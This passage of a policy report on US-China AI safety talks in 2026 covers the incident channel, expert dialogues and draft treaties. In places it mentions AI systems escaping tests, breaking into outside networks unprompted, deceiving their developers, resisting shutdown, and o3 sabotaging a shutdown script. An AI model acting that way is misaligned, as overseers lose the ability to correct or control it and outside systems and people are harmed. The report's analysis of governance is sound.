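The talks finally began the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two men discussed AI alongside their usual trade issues. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", standard diplomatic language that reveals very little.

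According to Roytburg, Bessent was more specific and said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. This was the first concrete proposal for a confidence-building measure in the official talks. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The ministry may have meant the first since the presidents' agreement in May.

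In 2024 security officials and diplomats led the talks, but in 2026 the men in charge were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. They had their presidents' confidence and a regular reason to meet, so AI no longer needed its own diplomatic process. But either government could also more easily hold back the AI talks because of a trade dispute. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

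### Amodei and Altman at the Security Council

On September 23, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security, and asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg's account sets out what Dario Amodei proposed:

1. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
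2. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments.
3. Finally, they would create a global system for alerts.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This weakens a common argument against regulation, that competition makes it impossible for any company to slow down. However, Altman was describing a voluntary decision, and a rule would make slowing down mandatory.

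The United States and China began with alerts, the last step in Amodei's plan. Starting there was easier because a government can send a warning without accepting any limit on what its companies build.

Amodei's example of a small agreement is easier to accept than it first appears. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits its members, including the United States and China, from developing biological weapons by any method. A new ban would therefore add little to the existing limits on governments. It would add more if it specified what AI developers must test for and which information their models must refuse to give. Compliance would still be difficult to verify. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001.

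The UN Charter allows the Security Council to impose obligations on every member state if it finds a threat to international peace. The Council did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all countries to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The United States and China both voted for it. A similar resolution on AI and biological weapons would be binding without a treaty or a US Senate vote. It could take weeks instead of years, though either country could veto it.

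Trump had ruled out anything of the kind the day before the session, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Other speakers at the Council also had objections. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to "retain human judgment and control" but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American chip controls and of rules that might favor a few leading models over open ones. The rules that Amodei and Altman want would indeed be easiest for large companies to meet, which is a good reason to examine the details. But the incidents at their own companies make it hard to dismiss the danger as a sales pitch.

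On the morning of September 24, hours before he met Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big subject of their talks, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Justice Department can prosecute people who misuse AI, but usually only after they have done so.

At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to manage AI for good, and he did not repeat Trump's view. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi suggested the two countries continue their dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI together. He added that they should learn from each other instead of guarding against each other, probably referring to the chip controls.

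Trump could approve Bessent's proposal for a channel between the two governments while denouncing global rules. In his public statements he objected to international bodies and to limits on American companies, and the channel involves neither.

### The two Washington texts

The governments published the results separately on September 25 and 26. The American version is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI.

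| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

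The two texts match closely enough to show that the negotiators had settled the wording in advance, which was already an improvement on the Beijing summit. The remaining differences are small, but the texts set different deadlines, which could have caused trouble because a meeting in October would have met only the American one.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The American term covers all AI, so the two terms have the same scope. But outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses humans, so a future official who reads only the American text could wrongly conclude that the channel covers only such systems.

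On the scale of outcomes, the incident channel is a confidence-building measure. The two texts announcing it are political commitments, and the dialogue is a forum that might produce more such commitments. Neither text mentions verification or gives a duration for the arrangements. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. That description also fits the AI results, although they were the first since Lima that the two governments had confirmed in nearly identical words.

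### How an incident channel could work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States within hours. If there were a working channel between the two governments, an American official could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, identify the computers the agent was using, and say whether the company had shut it down. Chinese officials would have less reason to retaliate, and the hospital could remove the agent sooner.

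The two governments would have to settle several points before that could happen. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It reported Bessent as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That leaves at least four questions:

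- **Seriousness.** If only damage in the other country counts, warnings may come too late. If every escape from a test counts, officials may receive so many that they stop reading them.
- **Ownership.** A criminal in a third country might attack an American bank with a Chinese model that anyone can download. China might reasonably answer that the incident is not its own.
- **Time.** A company needs days or weeks to work out what its agent did, but the other government needs to know within hours.
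- **Content.** A useful warning may reveal an unfixed software flaw, which the recipient could exploit.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the threshold for a warning matters. A narrow rule would not have required one, because Hugging Face is not a Chinese company. But Chinese developers publish many of their models on its website, and Beijing would have wanted to know whether an intruder had tampered with them.

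A government could also abuse the channel by ordering an attack and then reporting it as an accident. The recipient could not check the claim at the time. Every hotline has this weakness, but governments have still found hotlines useful because a false message can be exposed later, and the recipient would then not believe the next one.

There are encouraging precedents for adding duties to a communication channel. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 did not require either government to send any particular message. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The agreement was binding and took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a similar line for cyber incidents, and Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in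 the American election. Moscow received the warning but denied responsibility, so using the line did not settle the dispute.

China's record with such lines is less encouraging. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended several military channels with Washington. It did not agree to restore them until Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. American officials think a crisis line is most needed when relations are bad, whereas Chinese leaders have refused contact to show displeasure. An AI channel would be of little use in a crisis if Beijing treated it the same way.

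### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on November 10, expected the next summit, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

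Singer had recommended testing in May as the best starting point. Singer wanted the two governments to compare how they organize "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not share the prompts that draw out sensitive information, or the specialist data on fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. Singer also wanted the US government to consult AI companies, which know most about the models but have interests of their own. Such advice may have influenced Bessent's agenda, but testing is an obvious topic, and Siddiqui and colleagues had already proposed it in 2025.

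The presidents met on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation.

Yet Trump also spoke of guardrails afterward. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump now said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and added that, by Trump's account, the leaders had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. "Guardrails" could refer to the incident channel, to Bessent's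 claim about human involvement in military decisions, or to something the governments have not announced, so the reported agreement cannot be assessed until one of them explains the term.

China's account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), says Xi called for closer communication between the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI "always under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view. The paragraph on what both sides agreed mentions an action plan for the whole relationship, but not AI. According to the same account, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, so he seems to have welcomed AI as a subject for joint work.

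"Human control" is a popular phrase because it can mean many things. At the Security Council in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". To meet that standard, a developer would have to produce evidence, for example from tests in which a model has a chance to resist shutdown. Xi's version requires no evidence, and both governments could endorse it without changing anything. Beijing could also take it to mean that the state must control AI, which Chinese law already requires of public chatbots in many respects.

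It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. The presidents' conversation may have counted as the exchange, since Bessent had linked the dialogue to the Shenzhen summit. China's account of the summit mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. It is also unclear whether the channel is working yet. If the November meeting was only delayed, that would be a minor failure by diplomatic standards, but the two governments would still have missed the only deadline they set.

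### Obstacles inside the two governments

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiates on AI for the United States but does not control the agencies that would carry out an agreement. The Treasury neither tests frontier models nor regulates their developers. The government's testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. In May, when reporters asked about sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Bessent said that he knew nothing about the approvals and that Commerce would make such decisions. After the Treasury and Commerce disagreed openly in November, Bessent told CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", as AsiaOne reported, but those instructions have changed several times.

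American law also makes it harder for the president's science advisers to take part in technical talks. Since 2011, Congress has used annual spending laws to bar the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from bilateral cooperation with China unless the office certifies in advance that the activity poses no security risk.

US officials using the channel would also have to learn about incidents in time. No federal law requires developers to report them. California's law does, but it gives companies 15 days in most cases and has them report to a state office. An official in Washington might hear of an escaped AI agent from the press, after the Chinese government had already noticed it. The voluntary promises that companies made to the White House in September could help if they include prompt reporting to the government.

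Several Chinese bodies each hold part of the necessary authority. He Lifeng handles economic relations with the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led the talks in Geneva. The internet regulator supervises public AI services, while the industry ministry collects reports of software flaws. The police and the Ministry of State Security also have claims on anything involving hacking. Telling the United States about a Chinese failure would probably require approval from senior leaders, and junior officials have little incentive to ask for it quickly.

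Chinese rules from 2021 also restrict what companies and researchers can disclose. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization except the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a dangerous flaw in widely used American software, the laboratory could tell the company that makes it but not the US government. Only Chinese officials could tell the US government, and they might prefer to keep the flaw secret.

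None of these obstacles would prevent a simple channel between two named offices. They would matter much more for regular exchanges about how dangerous particular models are, because many agencies would have to agree on what to reveal.

### A first step or an empty one?

Analysts who welcome the September agreement value the channels it creates for talks more than its text. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the presidents' personal diplomacy was important, and that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A commentary from China Economic Net, a state news site, calls the dialogue a new regular platform for managing risks, and suggests that the two countries use it to assess risks together and agree on how to handle sudden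 dangers. In the United States, Singer thought 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024, because both sides now accepted that extreme risks were real.

The Cold War supports this view up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and within nine years they had also agreed to report nuclear accidents, limit missile defenses and take steps to avoid collisions at sea. But they wanted those agreements because of the missile crisis and a rough balance of forces, not because of the hotline. A similar interval starting in 2026 would end in 2035, well after the near term.

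A closer precedent, however, never led to a treaty. When Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, they also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. Trump's first administration replaced it with another, which met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed as relations deteriorated. The institutions lasted about two years.

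Skeptics in both countries have reasons to expect the same this time. Harding's doubts about guardrails that nobody can verify apply to the Washington texts. In China, Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* nearly two months after the summit that mistrust had stalled joint work on assessing risks. Bessent said in November that neither country should have illusions about their differences. After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Describing the other side's products as the threat makes it difficult to build a system of mutual warnings.

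The skeptics are right that the September agreement is not yet a settlement. It contains no rule about AI, and the only duty it created was to meet again. But an unverified channel still has value. Either government can benefit from a warning without inspecting the other, because the sender wants the recipient to believe it.

The channel would become a modest settlement if the two governments agreed on which incidents each must report, how soon and to whom, and then reported them. The agreement could be a few pages long, like the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents. It would not require a new institution or a Senate vote, and it would not limit any company's research. Experts could draft most of it, since the hardest part is defining a serious incident in technical terms.

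## Scientists' dialogues and expert panels since 2023

American and Chinese researchers have been jointly proposing rules for AI since October 2023, seven months before their governments first held talks on the subject. Their proposals are more specific than anything the two governments have signed, but it is hard to tell whether officials have used them.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

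Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, organizes the meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text of the fifth.

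| Meeting | Signatories | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Register powerful models, audit their developers, and shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Five red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
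| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others | Tests before release, delays for dangerous models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Scientists met at Ditchley Park just before the Bletchley summit. They warned that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which no government has required.

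In Beijing they agreed on the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should be able to do any of the following:

- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
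- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Some of these rules are more precise than most official texts, but words such as "unduly" and "serious" are still open to dispute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems this summer without being told to. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as serious.

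The 24 signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to IDAIS, "expressed enthusiasm". Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance as a sign of support. But attending a meeting commits a government to very little, and IDAIS has an interest in reporting a warm reception.

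FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the Venice meeting's proposals for enforcing the red lines. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a model would not cross these lines. An international body would coordinate those authorities and could later set standards for verification. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, countries could make market access depend on compliance, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting.

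The Shanghai dialogue focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Two signatories worked at a research institute under China's industry ministry. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who led the 2020 Cambridge–Beijing paper, also signed. His co-author Yi Zeng had signed the three earlier statements.

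The London statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists. It predicts that groups with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. The summer's incidents do not confirm this, because they involved the developers' own agents. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger testing and delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders and removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models.

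They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The change of subject also makes agreement more likely, because neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, whereas a rule against power-seeking AI would restrict their own developers' most advanced work.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and other private channels

IDAIS publishes its conclusions, but most Track 2 talks are private. The longest-running of these on AI is between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. The participants meet in neutral countries, and two private foundations have paid for the work, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). A former undersecretary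 of defense headed the American delegation at a Brookings event (2025).

The dialogue's main public product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it this January.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, said such talks are useful because officials seldom have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours. The talks also let experts explore an idea while both governments keep "total deniability", he said. He thought a Track 2 group could not claim better access than diplomats have and could only hope to contribute better ideas.

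There are many other channels. Tsinghua's center held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August 2026, AI was on the agenda of a "Track 1.5" meeting in Beijing, where Chinese officials joined think tanks and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit (Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026)). Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. But because such talks are private, it is hard for outsiders to judge what they achieve.

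### Reports, research priorities and a call for red lines

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts controlled the content. China nominated Yi Zeng for the first edition.

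China backed the 2026 report and the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). China's backing did not commit it to anything, because the report reviews evidence without recommending policies. At the New Delhi summit, Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson said something was missing between scientific evidence and legislation. They suggested that scientists set out possible policies without choosing among them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

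The Singapore Consensus of 2025 lists priorities for technical research on how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and control them after release. It had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to Li's essay in China Focus. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and contributors to the new edition include researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Huawei (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus* (2026)). Rivals can easily agree on what to study because each can use the results without accepting any limits on its own AI.

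In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. They urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The call gave examples of limits but left the choice to governments. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not started formal negotiations on such an agreement.

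The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, and Bengio is one of its chairs. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control, and found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down (Rudaw). The best-known examples come from experiments, including one in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to turn it off.

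The panel's report informed the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States, which had voted against the panel's members, sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Giving governments the same evidence therefore does not necessarily change what each wants to discuss.

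### What became of the 2020 recommendations

The 2020 paper recommended joint research, better translation, conferences that alternate between continents, and exchanges of young researchers. Academics have at least partly carried out the first three.

The conferences match the recommendation closely. IDAIS has alternated between Europe and China but has never met in the United States. After both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. Nothing comparable has happened in Washington. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng, who co-wrote the paper, also led a third annual workshop in December 2022 (CSER, *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance*, 2023).

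Translation has improved too. IDAIS publishes its statements in both languages, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, explains Chinese policy in an English newsletter. But translations still contain errors. In the English version of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Governments negotiating a threshold in FLOP will need to check the numbers in both languages, since even scientists who agree with each other published two sets of figures.

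American and Chinese scientists continue to do joint research on a large scale. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted about 10,000 AI publications with co-authors from the two countries in 2021, roughly four times as many as in 2010 and 2.5 times as many as for Britain and China, the next most frequent pair. Growth slowed to 2.1 percent in 2021. More recent figures cover less of the field. *Wired* examined the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 of 5,290 (2.7 percent) had authors from institutions in both countries in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) a year earlier. Most of this research has nothing to do with safety or law, so it shows only that scientists in the two countries can still work together.

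Exchanges have gone worst. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to about 266,000 in 2024–25, by the Institute of International Education's count. The pandemic explains part of the fall, but both governments have also made academic contact harder:

- **Visas.** Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military. In May 2025 it said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, although Trump later said that 600,000 of them would be welcome.
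- **Investigations.** From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a program against Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several academics, and some of the cases collapsed.
- **Funding and official support.** In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.
- **Chinese security rules.** China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States.

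Chinese scholars also have less freedom to contradict their government. Li wrote that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or an official one. China's main AI safety network includes two institutes with direct government ties. Such ties make a Chinese signature weaker evidence of independent scientific judgment but stronger evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, since an employee of a ministry's institute would be unlikely to sign a statement the ministry strongly opposed.

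### What influence can be shown

The clearest case of Track 2 influence concerns military communication. After China cut off several military channels in August 2022, American officials used Track 2 meetings to suggest how talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took the results into formal negotiations. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, described this to NPR. Because she was in charge of the policy, her account is much better evidence than a participant's impression. But here the government supplied the ideas and used the experts to test them.

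The claim about nuclear weapons is weaker. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in talks on military AI, told NPR that "years of quiet dialogue" had made the Lima statement possible. The talks may well have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea. But the United States had already adopted the principle in 2022, and Jake Sullivan emphasizes official diplomacy in his accounts of the negotiation. Shanahan was also judging the success of talks he had taken part in, as was the Soviet scientist who credited Pugwash with several treaties.

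#### Red lines

The idea of red lines is easy to follow through published texts. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the red lines in March, and two months after the Beijing meeting the company joined the Seoul companies' promise on risk thresholds. A link is plausible, but the more likely sources of that promise are the thresholds Anthropic published in September 2023 and the British and South Korean governments, which wrote the Seoul promises with the companies.

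In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of future systems copying themselves, acquiring outside resources and seeking power. These warnings are close to the first two red lines. Several signatories advise Chinese government bodies, and officials had heard the proposal in person. Still, the framework does not prohibit systems capable of these behaviors, and Western researchers had been writing about the same risks for years.

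The concern had reached the top of the Chinese government by July 2026, when Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai also says that AI must always remain under human control and, like the London statement three months earlier, mentions threats to critical infrastructure.

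Xi and the chair's statement both called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but this does not show that Chinese officials copied the scientists. Xi had used nearly the same formula in April 2025, when the Communist Party's Politburo met to study AI. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI researcher, briefed that meeting. Three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he warned publicly that AI might escape control by improving itself. His remarks to the Politburo are not public, but the briefing shows that Chinese scientists can reach the country's top leaders, who could therefore hear about loss of control without an international dialogue.

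#### The incident channel

The incident channel has a similar history. The scientists in Venice proposed incident reporting in September 2024. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's center, who belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called for stronger "communication channels regarding major AI incidents". In September 2026, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious incidents.

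But officials were already working on the idea in May. Shortly before Trump's trip, The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Officials said alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the discussions. Experts had already proposed the channel, but governments wanted it because of the new danger. The two governments could also have taken the idea from the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents rather than from a recent paper.

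| Idea | What experts did | What governments did | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting military talks | Discussed possible levels and topics | Resumed talks after November 2023 | An official describes using Track 2 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Discussed it privately for years | Issued the Lima statement in 2024 | Participants' testimony |
| Red lines | Published five in March 2024 | Warned of loss of control but set no shared limits | Briefings to Chinese officials, and similar wording |
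| Incident channel | Proposed incident reporting from 2024 | Agreed to a channel in September 2026 | Similar proposals, but no documented source |

The best-documented effect of Track 2 has therefore been on how the two governments talk. No published evidence shows that a joint expert text led either government to restrict an AI developer.

### Do the experts agree, and do they know enough?

The IDAIS statements make scientific opinion look more united than it is. The organizers invite people who take extreme risks seriously, and Bengio, Russell and Yao have signed all five statements. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed none of the first four. LeCun disagrees with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether large models can lead to human-level general intelligence, a dispute that Xiao and colleagues also describe.

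The group's shift from power-seeking in the Beijing statement to cyberattacks and biology in London makes its position easier to support. A scientist who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still support DNA screening, but the shift leaves the most extreme risks for later.

Companies also hold much of the knowledge that the group needs. Employees of Zhipu, ByteDance and Anthropic have signed IDAIS statements, but nobody from OpenAI or Google signed the first four. Without people from those companies, the group can recommend what developers should test for but cannot know how the strongest unreleased models would perform.

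Expert talks can also do harm. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable their country's models are. It recommends choosing topics that carry little of this risk. The risk is greatest in private meetings between people who know current models well, but those meetings also offer the most useful information.

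### Preparation or substitute?

The most political objection is that dialogues let governments appear to act while avoiding decisions. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that Track 2 can "buy time" and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Chinese officials can welcome scientists and praise their statement without changing a rule, and American officials can leave a difficult subject to think tanks.

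Li argues in China Focus that research cooperation cannot replace policy but creates the conditions for it. Scientists develop a shared vocabulary, common knowledge of the risks and personal contacts, which governments can use when politics allows. Li thinks this work survived the political freeze partly because private foundations pay for it. By contrast, cooperation on climate change shrank during Trump's first term because it had depended on the two presidents and their envoys.

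Later events support part of this argument. Li wrote that no official framework had followed the leaders' meeting of October 2025 and that one might not emerge under Trump, but the two governments agreed on one within the year. Experts who had discussed AI incidents and testing for years were available to advise them. In November, Brookings held a public discussion of how to carry out the new dialogue and channel (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)).

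Preparation might also have prevented some of the trouble at the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. The delegations were mismatched, and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, called the meeting "shambolic". By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years. Its participants could have predicted the mismatch, and perhaps did, but their knowledge was of little use unless officials asked for it.

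Li accepts that the research rarely reaches policymakers, especially in Washington, where security think tanks have more influence than Track 2 participants. For example, the two governments announced their September dialogue under different names despite the experts' glossary. The essay proposes people to take the experts' definitions to each country's standards body, government jobs for Track 2 participants, and regular briefings for officials and legislators. Li's main example of a successful move into government is Jade Leung, who went from AI governance research at Oxford to OpenAI and then to Britain's AI safety institute. Her career shows that researchers can gain influence this way, but in Britain rather than the United States or China.

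## Draft treaties and how compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China has published a draft treaty on frontier models, so the detailed proposals come from researchers. Most would limit or supervise large training runs, because these need thousands of scarce chips that outsiders might be able to count. The proposals differ on whether to ban the largest runs or only supervise them, and few include much detail on how an agreement would end.

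### A treaty that pauses unsafe models

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and drew on them for a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could go on building more powerful models as long as each one passed outside checks:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a threshold of training compute and revise it as the technology changed.
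2. If a developer trained a model above the threshold, the institutes would examine it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private auditors would check how well the developer protected the model from theft and managed risk.
4. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member governments would have to make the developer pause.

Companies that rent out computing power would also have to identify their customers and report how much each one used. Unlike the Council of Europe convention, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Some earlier proposals would have let an international laboratory build models that nobody else was allowed to build, but Scholefield and colleagues included no such exemption. They thought the treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

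The fourth step depends on a judgment that the institutes can't yet make reliably. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but passing doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A developer told to pause could therefore dispute whether its model was dangerous.

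Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so members would need to recognize each other's results. In practice, the United States and China would each have to accept the other government's word that its country's models were safe. The treaty leaves enforcement to each member government and states no penalty for a government that lets its own developers carry on.

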